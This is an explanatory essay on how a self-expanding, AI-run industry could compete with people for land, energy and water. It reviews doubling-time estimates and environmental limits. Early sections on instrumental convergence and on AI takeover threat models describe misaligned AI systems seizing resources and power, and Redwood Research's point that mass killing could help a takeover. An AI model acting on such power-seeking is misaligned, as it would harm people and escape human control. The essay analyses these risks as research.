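# Competition for physical resources between people and advanced AI during rapid industrial growth

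## What the dispute is about: AI-run industry and the resources people live on

Some researchers who study the long-run risks of AI ask what would happen to people if AI systems could run mines, factories and power plants without human workers. Such an industry could use its output to expand. Each new plant would take up land, energy, water and materials that people also depend on. The dispute is about how much of these resources people would keep as the industry grew.

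Suppose a farming district lies next to a growing complex of automated factories. As long as the factories need workers, their owners have a reason to keep the district habitable, because workers need food, water and air. Once robots do the work, that reason disappears. The complex covers the fields with solar panels, draws down the river for cooling and buys up the local power supply. One reply to this concern is that the people of the district need very little, and that an industry able to mine asteroids could easily build around them. Most of the dispute is about whether this reply is correct, and whether anyone would act on it if it were. No such industry exists yet, so the arguments consist of rough calculations, a few formal models and a good deal of guesswork.

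### Growth that feeds on itself

The discussion often refers to two feedback loops. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, so cognitive ability rises much faster than it would through human research alone. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so physical output compounds without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, treats the industrial loop as the later and slower of the two. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run millions of copies of it, whereas producing millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. Forethought envisions a set of factories and machines that make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

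Such growth is usually measured by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate of *g* per year, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, so an economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. For robots that build robots with present-day physical technology, Forethought tentatively estimates an initial doubling time on the order of one year. The table compares the two rates.

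| Doublings | Size (start = 1) | Years needed at one doubling a year | Years needed at 3 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 69 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 115 |
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 161 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 230 |

Suppose automated industry starts out on 0.1 per cent of the world's land and always needs the same area per unit of output. After nine doublings of output it would cover about half of all land, and the tenth would require slightly more land than there is. Using technology to halve the land needed per unit of output would allow only one more doubling, which takes a year at the faster rate. Real growth might slow down long before this point, or move to deserts, the sea or space. Still, the example shows how an industry's needs can look negligible beside human needs for most of its history and then exceed them within two or three doublings.

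### Why almost any aim creates a use for matter and energy

Human owners and governments would have their own reasons to push for this growth. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and, as Forethought notes, it would also enable military technologies that rival states will compete to develop. According to an older argument, an AI system would itself have a use for more matter and energy, almost regardless of what its makers built it to do.

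An early version comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess-playing robot that ranks its possible actions by how much chess success it expects from each. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy computing power, so the robot ranks acquiring either one highly. The ranking does not include harm to other people unless someone has added it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, extends the point to space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), since having more of these helps with almost every goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his website, adds that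 an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because those goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but filing one helps with nearly everything else they want to do. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a very capable system to start caring about people simply because it is capable.

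Even a system with a modest goal may keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking sacrifices nothing it values and no other action serves the goal better. Similarly, an agent that cares only about one small region of space could use resources from other regions to defend it.

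A formal model shows more exactly what the argument needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into *n* regions and let an agent choose actions in each. The agent's score is a sum over the final states of the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. People might live in such a region. Suppose some course of action there yields new resources and replaces whatever it used up, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as went into making it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". They prove that an agent that planned to extract nothing from the region can add the cheap lunch to its plan without lowering its score, provided the plan leaves the necessary inputs free. If the new resources make a better action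 possible elsewhere, the score goes up.

The proof is simple, as the paper acknowledges, and its result depends mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that the agent is exactly indifferent to the region, without even a slight fondness for it, and that there is only one decision-maker, so nobody bargains, resists or retaliates. Either assumption could fail in the real world, and that could change the result.

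An AI system can therefore have a reason to acquire some resources without having a reason to take all of them. Most people could find some use for their neighbour's garden, but they leave it alone because taking it would be wrong, illegal, or more trouble than it is worth. An AI system, too, has reason to take another hectare only if the gain outweighs the effort and any damage to other things the system values. Bostrom acknowledges some of these limits. Agents without efficient technology for gathering resources may gain too little from expansion to justify it, and agents with equally powerful rivals may find that others have already claimed what they could reach.

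Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents with very different goals would seek power. He doubts that the claim predicts much, because without knowing an agent's goals we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. I think the argument that AI would seek power is weakest where an AI system is one actor among many, under laws that others can enforce, and strongest where nothing remains that could stop the system.

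### Side effects, lawful competition and force

People might lose their resources through an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, excludes cases in which AI systems acquire power by paying or trading with people, as long as the systems largely keep their side of the deals. It also excludes cases in which a group of humans controls the AI.

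People could lose resources as a side effect of growth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the extreme case of an AI system that would freeze life on Earth by surrounding the Sun with collectors to harvest its light. Milder cases look like ordinary pollution on a much larger scale. None of this requires a misaligned AI, because factories that do exactly what their human owners ask can ruin the air and water of people who cannot make the owners stop.

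Lawful competition could have a similar result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hectare of wheat earns a farmer $500 a year and an operator of solar-powered data centres can pay $5,000 for the same hectare. The landowner will probably rent to the operator. If this happens across a region, food becomes more expensive, and robots may also have pushed down the wages people use to buy it. People who own land or shares might do very well, while people who live on their wages could be outbid for necessities.

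People's share of an economy can also shrink without their selling anything. If they own half of it and their half stays the same size while the other half doubles ten times, they end up with about a thousandth of the total. They have lost no property, but they can now bid very little for land or power compared with the other owners. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He writes that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them around.

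AI systems could also take resources by force, and so could people using obedient AI systems. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent trades and cooperates only while this brings it more than taking the resources would. Redwood Research adds that killing large numbers of people might make an AI takeover more likely to succeed, or make power easier to keep afterwards. Forethought warns that a nation with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. Such a nation could seize its neighbours' land even if all its AI systems followed orders.

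A misaligned AI could cause any of these losses, but none of them strictly requires one, and side effects and lawful competition do not require anyone to seize power. These losses can also occur together. Redwood Research expects that if AI systems took over and had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. In that scenario, the takeover would remove people's ability to object to the expansion, which would then kill them.

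### The claim that sparing people is cheap

A more careful version of the farming district's reply is that, if an AI-run industry can eventually draw on resources far beyond the Earth, keeping people alive and supplied with what they need would take only a tiny share of everything that whoever controls the industry could ever obtain. Even a weak reason to spare people might therefore be enough.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to Frank Tipler, writing in 2015, the view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could ultimately reach. It concludes only that a very small motive to do so could be enough to prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, not that people would keep their political power or even their surroundings.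 An AI system with such a motive might keep people alive in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere outside.

Whether the claim holds, and how much comfort it offers, depends on several questions.

- What is the cost small in comparison with? One can measure it against all the galaxies that an industry starting from Earth might some day reach, or against the land and energy available on Earth during the first years of growth.
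- Who pays it? The payer might be a single AI system in control of everything, a company with human shareholders, a government, or one of many AI systems that each control a little.
- Why would they pay? Concern for people, legal duties, trade and fear of retaliation are all possible reasons, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, replies that a low price does not by itself supply any of them.
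- What are the payer's rivals doing in the meantime? If an industry holds back for the sake of people, it matters whether the resources it leaves alone stay with those people or go to a competitor that did not hold back.

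## How fast an automated industry could grow

How soon people would have to compete with automated industry for land and energy depends on how quickly that industry could double in size. Today's economies take decades to double. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, attributes this mainly to labour, because workers can't be manufactured, however cheap machines become. A clothing firm with a hundred sewing machines and a hundred machinists gains little from buying another hundred machines with nobody to run them. People therefore have little reason to put most of what they produce into new factories. They consume about four-fifths of it, and most of the rest goes on replacing worn-out equipment.

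Once robots can sew and factories can make more robots, the firm can buy robot operators along with its machines. The factories that make both can expand in the same way. In standard growth theory, an economy already using the best technology can grow only as fast as people find new ideas. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that this limit applies only while workers cannot be manufactured. An economy that builds its own workers can grow by building more of them, without new science.

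An earlier report from the same organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion from economic theory. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* found that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. It defined explosive growth as 30 per cent a year, which would double world output every two to three years. These models treat all machines and buildings as a single stock of capital, so they are a poor guide to how long real steel mills and power stations would take to double.

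### Three stages and two rough estimates

In a 2025 Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. A builder might wear a phone whose camera lets an AI system follow the work and give advice, while other systems coordinate the whole site. They guess that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined gain to tenfold, after which the amount of physical work people can do limits output.

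In the next stage, robots remove that limit by taking over the manual work. In the final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines assemble a wide range of structures. These machines could copy themselves faster than factories can, because smaller things take less time to build.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robot industry in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology. One compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of production, but they expect robots to be cheaper than human workers and day-and-night operation to offset the remaining labour cost. Better management by AI could then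 cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short an estimate of the doubling time, because the $100,000 price is for robots made in existing factories. Doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, at great expense. Davidson and Hadshar find that these extra costs become minor once the doubling time is about two years, so they settle on one to two years. They then halve this, because AI systems would do the design and planning that people are now paid to do.

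The appendix that contains both estimates gives less weight to the robot's earnings than to the factory comparison, and it concludes with "a few years" instead of one. The estimates make a doubling time of decades look unlikely if automation is complete, but they are too imprecise to distinguish one year from three. They also leave out most of what factories depend on. A robot factory needs steel, and making steel takes ore and electricity, so the mines and power stations would have to double too.

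### Growth rates from the input-output tables

Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covers that whole chain. It uses input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables list what each industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium, for instance, show the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly they wear out. Binder used the US tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries.

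Everything an economy produces in a year has to go somewhere. If trade with other countries is left out, the balance is:

output = inputs used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption

Suppose an economy has only one industry (the figures here are invented). Making $100 of goods uses up $40 of the industry's own goods and wears out $10 of equipment, which leaves $50. If nobody consumes anything, all $50 can become new capital. If $80 of capital is enough to produce $100 of goods a year, the new capital adds $62.50 to annual output. With continuous reinvestment, the economy grows at a rate of about 62% per year and doubles in a little over 13 months.

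With many industries, the balance has to hold for every good at once. Let x be the list of all industries' outputs. Let A give the inputs per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital that each dollar of annual output requires. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, then:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with positive output in every industry. The g for that mix is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy can sustain. It is high if industries need little capital per dollar of output and use up little of what they make.

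Binder first assumes that labour costs nothing. The growth rate is then 0.61 per year if plants run as they do now. But many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, and robots could keep them running. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency if they were staffed around the clock and stopped only for needs like maintenance and cooling. The rate is 0.85 per year at this "emergency utilisation". Binder then adds costs that this simple version omits.

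| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Plus more expensive mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Plus construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots and computing make little difference because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working nearly all the time, it pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses an estimate of how much calculation would match a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If robots cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much computing, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, which means doubling every 18 months. That result is hard to reconcile with Binder's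 August article, where he writes that a tenfold rise in these costs would not significantly affect growth.

The main problem in the next row is oil. Metal ores get poorer as miners use up the best deposits, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output, and Binder finds enough minerals for a much larger economy. Oil would run short sooner, because building the capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of what is left. He gets 0.70 by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require, an increase meant to cover both poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels.

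His separate figures for a fully electric economy are lower, at 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage and 0.50 with nuclear power. If consumption and construction lags reduced the solar figure by the same proportion as in the table, it would fall to about 0.2 per year, a doubling every three to four years. An industry that stopped burning fossil fuels to protect the climate would therefore grow considerably more slowly than the table suggests, at least with today's methods.

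Construction delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished building aren't yet producing anything. If the rest of the economy doubles every ten months, steel that sits in an unfinished building for two years could have contributed to two doublings elsewhere. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders bring in materials gradually, so the average piece waits only about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

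The bottom row depends on what people want, which can't be worked out from a table of industrial purchases. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later, and he offers the result only as an illustration. In a simpler case he gives, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. He expects rivalry between firms and between countries to keep reinvestment high.

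The American figures are fairly typical. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and set aside Britain and Ireland, whose figures looked unreliable. At current utilisation, the remaining countries ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. These results assume that robots and AI systems can do every job in the tables. The calculation also includes only things that industries produce, so it doesn't account for shortages of land, rivers or clean air.

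### Why the first doubling would take several years

These growth rates assume an economy whose mix of output already favours growth. Today's economy produces a lot of health care, retail and restaurant meals, and few machine tools. In the fastest-growing mix, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of American output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Businesses such as restaurants can't switch to making machine tools, so the economy would first have to build new factories, using machinery that is itself in short supply.

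In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition with an imaginary planner who decides where each new piece of capital goes and must keep people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start from so little. Energy grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses it as a measure of the whole economy's size.

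With plants running around the clock, energy output doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 and reaches eight times its present level after 4.9. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years. If the economy invests half of its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save the planner a few months at most. Most of them are in use, and a large part of the rest is housing, which is of little help in making machines. Starting small matters less than one might expect, because seven doublings make up for an automated sector that starts 130 times smaller. In a simplified version of the model, the whole economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national output into the automated sector, and in about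 twelve if they put in only 0.1 per cent.

A real transition would have no planner. Investors might hesitate, and the first robot factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But businesses may shift a good deal of capital into automation before AI systems can do every job. Binder acknowledges both possibilities but models neither.

His August article suggests that in the meantime investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. This would make physical goods more expensive at first, and more people might work in factories during the boom. People and industry could therefore start competing for materials before there was any abundance to share.

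### Faster methods and the limit set by energy

The analysis so far assumes that robots do people's jobs with methods that suited people. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster growth could be if industry changed those methods but used only technology that exists or has existed. An automated mining company needs no head office or driver's cabs. It could also buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a 30-year lifespan adds little value when the economy will be vastly larger long before then.

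Returning to older production methods would also speed growth. American manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. With cheap robot labour, some of the old labour-intensive methods would make sense again. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate with all these changes together is between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He calls the changes a grab bag and is much more confident in the savings on offices than in the rest.

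Construction lags take a larger bite at these speeds. If an economy without lags would grow at rate k, and new capital takes L years to come into use, its actual growth rate g satisfies:

g = k × e^(−gL)

With a construction lag of half a year, an economy that would otherwise grow at 2 per year grows at about 1.1. Making its capital twice as productive would raise the growth rate without a lag to 4, but with the lag, growth only reaches about 1.7. Beyond some point, shortening the lag raises growth more than making capital more productive.

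New technology could speed up growth further. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before experience in making them doubles the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so self-copying machines with some kind of brain are possible at that speed. The comparison is loose because animals reproduce without the steelworks and other plants that robot production needs.

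Energy sets a firmer limit, because it takes energy to build anything that produces energy. The solar panels in today's large installations must run for about a year to produce the energy that went into building them, a period called the energy payback time. Even if all their output went into making more panels, the stock could grow at a continuous rate of at most about 100% per year, doubling about every eight months. An economy that ran on such panels could not keep growing faster than that either, however good its robots were.

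Binder estimates how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy needed to build it if engineers cared only about rapid copying. His minimal design has cables, batteries and very thin panels that last one year instead of twenty-five. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, a promising type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. A version that stores power and sends it 1,000 km would generate the energy needed to build it in about ten days.

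Building the factories also takes energy. In a slowly growing economy, the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. If the economy doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only weeks old, so the construction energy per tonne of metal is far higher. When Binder includes this energy, along with the time it takes to make and move materials and build the plants, the shortest possible doubling time is between roughly ten days and a month, depending on the design.

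These figures assume decades of engineering advances and plentiful robot labour. They are also a bound on energy supply alone. An economy also needs robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have long supply chains, and Binder finds it much harder to work out from physics how fast industry could copy them. With present-day technology, even free energy would raise his maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would become the limit instead. The result shows that energy need not prevent very fast growth, but it is not a forecast that the world economy will double every month.

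### Robot parts, stubborn tasks and low forecasts

Actual robot production grows much more slowly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated the output of five kinds of robot and found an average doubling time of about three years. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months, but from almost nothing, and reached only about 16,000 in 2025. Production of robotic arms was much larger, at about 570,000, but takes around eight years to double.

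Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. Past emergencies, such as the American build-up of fighter planes in the Second World War, multiplied the annual growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would let the output of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones double every 10 to 16 months. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

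Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful, except for precision reducers, the sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, present supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers could expand, since making reducers requires no clean rooms and far less precision than making chips. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

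This conflicts with Binder's results less than it seems. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots, which is the process Binder studies. Their figures are a better guide to the early years, when there are few capable robots. Binder's model passes 20 million robots around its fourth year, which he considers broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimates, allowing for a delay at the start.

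Doubling the supply of advanced computer chips every year might be harder than doubling the supply of gears. Binder doubts that chips would limit growth, because they make up a small part of the capital needed. But he has not studied the question in detail, and he accepts that such a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry in his tables.

Economists who study AI often expect far less growth. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He lowers this to under 0.53 per cent because AI systems have trouble learning tasks that depend heavily on context and lack a clear measure of success. Binder objects that such estimates in effect assume that AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. He argues that forecasting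 slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, which may be correct but is a claim about technology rather than economics.

The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machines made goods extremely cheap, physical output could grow much faster than its monetary value. Physical output matters more to anyone worried about land and energy.

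A stronger objection is that some tasks resist automation. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in their model speeds up, but "remarkably" slowly, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If a factory needs both welding and inspection, doubling the welding adds little output while inspection stays the same. The tasks that people still do therefore limit output. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes earlier work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that found something similar, with the sectors that are hardest to improve limiting growth.

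Binder replies that people whose work was automated could move to the tasks that were left. If people still had to do one task in 20, he reckons that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

A formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes it possible to check this. It concerns research, but the same reasoning applies to production. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed:

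R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, it does not make up for it at all. With α at 0.95 and σ at zero, the ceiling is 20 times what people could do alone, which is Binder's figure. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 400 times. Output can therefore double between four and nine times even if AI systems cannot do a few of the tasks. After that, growth can continue only as fast as AI systems take over the remaining tasks, and the main disagreement between Binder and his opponents is about how fast that will be.

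The reply assumes that people can move freely between jobs. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), each skill has its own limited supply of people, so a surplus of accountants would not relieve a shortage of electricians. Human labour remains essential in that model if even one indispensable physical task is beyond any amount of computing power. But the model assumes that such tasks exist, so it is not evidence that they do. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out that incomplete automation could still bring a short burst of explosive growth if it happened within about ten years. Even a short burst could change how much land and energy industry needs.

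Binder also answers several other objections. Haircuts and childcare may become very expensive compared with manufactured goods, but this does not stop factories from multiplying. New ideas may get harder to find, but his calculation does not depend on them. Businesses may take years to adopt the technology, which would delay growth without preventing it. Governments could forbid it, but he thinks the profits would be so large that some country would allow it.

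These answers are most convincing about what is physically possible. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but establish "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair. The input-output tables can show that steel, machines and power stations would not prevent a doubling every year or two, but they contain no information about when robots will be able to replace the people who work in those industries, or whether governments will allow it.

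### Robots and automated research in 2026

By August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, and AI systems had begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open mathematical problems. Yet his attempts to have AI systems do his job had failed, and he judged them not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also explains that progress in automated research slows if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

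Robots were further behind. They could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids could not do much useful work, and that buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Price was less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, less than half the price Binder assumes for a robot body.

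Binder expects robots to catch up quickly once AI systems can do every job a person can do remotely. People have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery, so machines can already do skilled physical work if a competent operator controls them. But much of that work was slow and specialised, and people chose remote control only where they could not be present themselves. These examples are weaker evidence that robots could soon run a steel mill or a building site at the low cost his growth rates assume.

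## How industrial growth could make the Earth unliveable for people

People need farmland, clean water, sunlight and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. A large enough industry could deprive them of any of these without attacking anyone. World energy use is now about 18 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), and the dangers are easiest to compare by how many times that figure would have to double to reach each one. Physics largely determines the number of doublings, but how long they take depends on the growth rate. Two cases cover most of the range. One is a doubling every 1.2 years, roughly Binder's result for existing technology with construction delays but no household consumption. The other is a doubling every two to four weeks, near the limit he derives for energy supply after decades of engineering advances.

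### Land for solar panels

Solar panels compete with farming for land because their output depends on the area they cover. Binder estimates that panels on all the world's land would supply about 6 petawatts (PW), or 6,000 terawatts. This averages about 40 watts per square metre over day and night. His thin panels would produce that much at a sunny site, where each square metre receives an average of about 200 watts of sunlight. They would convert a quarter of it into electricity, then lose a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring. Much of the world's land is cloudier or nearer the poles, so the real maximum is lower than 6 PW.

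Going from 18 TW to 6 PW takes 8.4 doublings, which would take about ten years at 1.2 years per doubling, or four to eight months at two to four weeks per doubling. Both figures assume that nothing interrupts growth, whether a shortage, a war, a law or a lack of investors.

| Solar power supply | Doublings from today | Years at 1.2 years each | Share of land under panels | Copper needed (million tonnes) |
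|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 TW | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 16 |
| 100 TW | 2.5 | 3 | 1.7% | 88 |
| 1 PW | 5.8 | 7 | 17% | 884 |
| 6 PW | 8.4 | 10 | 100% | 5,269 |

After seven years, solar panels would cover a sixth of the land, and most of them could still fit in deserts, but three years later they would cover all of the land.

Metals might run short before land does. The 1,500 million tonnes of copper resources in Binder's table would be enough to cover only about 28 per cent of the land with solar panels, though he writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of it. A copper shortage would still do little to protect farmland, because aluminium can replace copper in most cables.

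Competition for land begins much earlier if industry has to respect existing land uses. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, use an estimate of renewable energy that accounts in detail for land use and puts the practical limit at 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or 23 to 114 TW on average. Starting from today's level, an industry doubling every 1.2 years would reach the upper figure in 2.7 doublings, or a little over three years. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) concludes more generally that if growth is to continue indefinitely, renewable energy must compete for space with natural ecosystems or other economic activities.

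Governments could protect farmland by law, provided they could enforce the law against whoever owned the machines. Without that protection, landowners might sell their fields to the highest bidder. Industry could also spare farmland by putting solar panels on the sea or switching to nuclear power, which needs far less land but heats the planet.

### Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels

A fast-growing industry has a reason to burn coal, oil and gas first, because switching to solar power would slow its growth. According to Binder's figures, the US oil and gas industry takes about six weeks to produce the oil and gas used, directly or indirectly, to build equipment like its own. The equivalent time for electricity from present-day solar panels is about 19 months.

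The damage from fossil fuels would depend mostly on the total amount burned. According to the economist Wim Naudé's discussion paper *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, raise carbon dioxide in the air from about 425 to 2,000 parts per million, and warm the world by 4 to 10 °C. People now burn roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. If that rate doubled every 1.2 years, the total would pass 5 trillion tonnes in about ten years, with half of it burned in the last 1.2 years. This is a worst case, because oil would run short well before then. Most of the carbon would have to come from coal, and coal mining would have to expand as fast as the rest of industry.

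Heat becomes directly lethal when sweating no longer cools the body. The relevant measure is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can produce in the surrounding air. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, a person can no longer shed heat, and Naudé puts the survival time at six hours. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that some regions would start to reach this level at 7 °C of global warming. People there could survive in cooled buildings, but farm animals and workers could not survive outdoors.

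Slower growth using the same fuels would mainly delay the warming, because temperature rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon emitted. To prevent the warming, industry would have to leave most of the coal in the ground or capture the carbon dioxide.

### Toxic waste and water

Pollution is harder to estimate because it depends on which materials and processes an industry uses. Reiner Kümmel's *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (2024) traces the problem to thermodynamics, since every process converts energy and produces entropy, a measure of disorder. Some waste is therefore inevitable, but this does not determine how poisonous the waste is or where it ends up.

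The cells in Binder's fast-growing solar design contain lead, and covering all land with them would take 361 million tonnes of it, or about 2.4 grams per square metre. If nobody collected the panels at the end of their one-year life, rain could wash lead from torn ones into soil and rivers. Mining would leave far more waste. Producing a tonne of copper means processing roughly 200 tonnes of rock, so the copper for 1 PW of solar power would leave about 177 billion tonnes of crushed rock. The world economy uses just over 90 billion tonnes of materials a year, according to a figure Naudé cites.

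Filters, recycling and lined waste ponds can prevent most such damage, but they protect people more than machines. A robot can work in air that would make a person ill, and a chip factory that needs clean air and water can purify its own supply indoors. With no human workers to protect, operators would pay for these measures mainly because the law required it or because they cared about people living nearby.

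Water use has grown more slowly than energy use so far. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that fresh water use rose by 1.6 per cent a year between 1960 and 2014, compared with about 2.1 per cent for power since 1965. The main new demand would probably be cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat, so an industry running on 3 PW and cooled only this way would evaporate roughly 40,000 cubic kilometres a year, about as much as all the world's rivers carry to the sea. That point is 7.4 doublings away, though dry regions would run short far sooner. Shortages would be fairly easy to prevent, because plants can be cooled with seawater or with air, as the batteries in Binder's design are.

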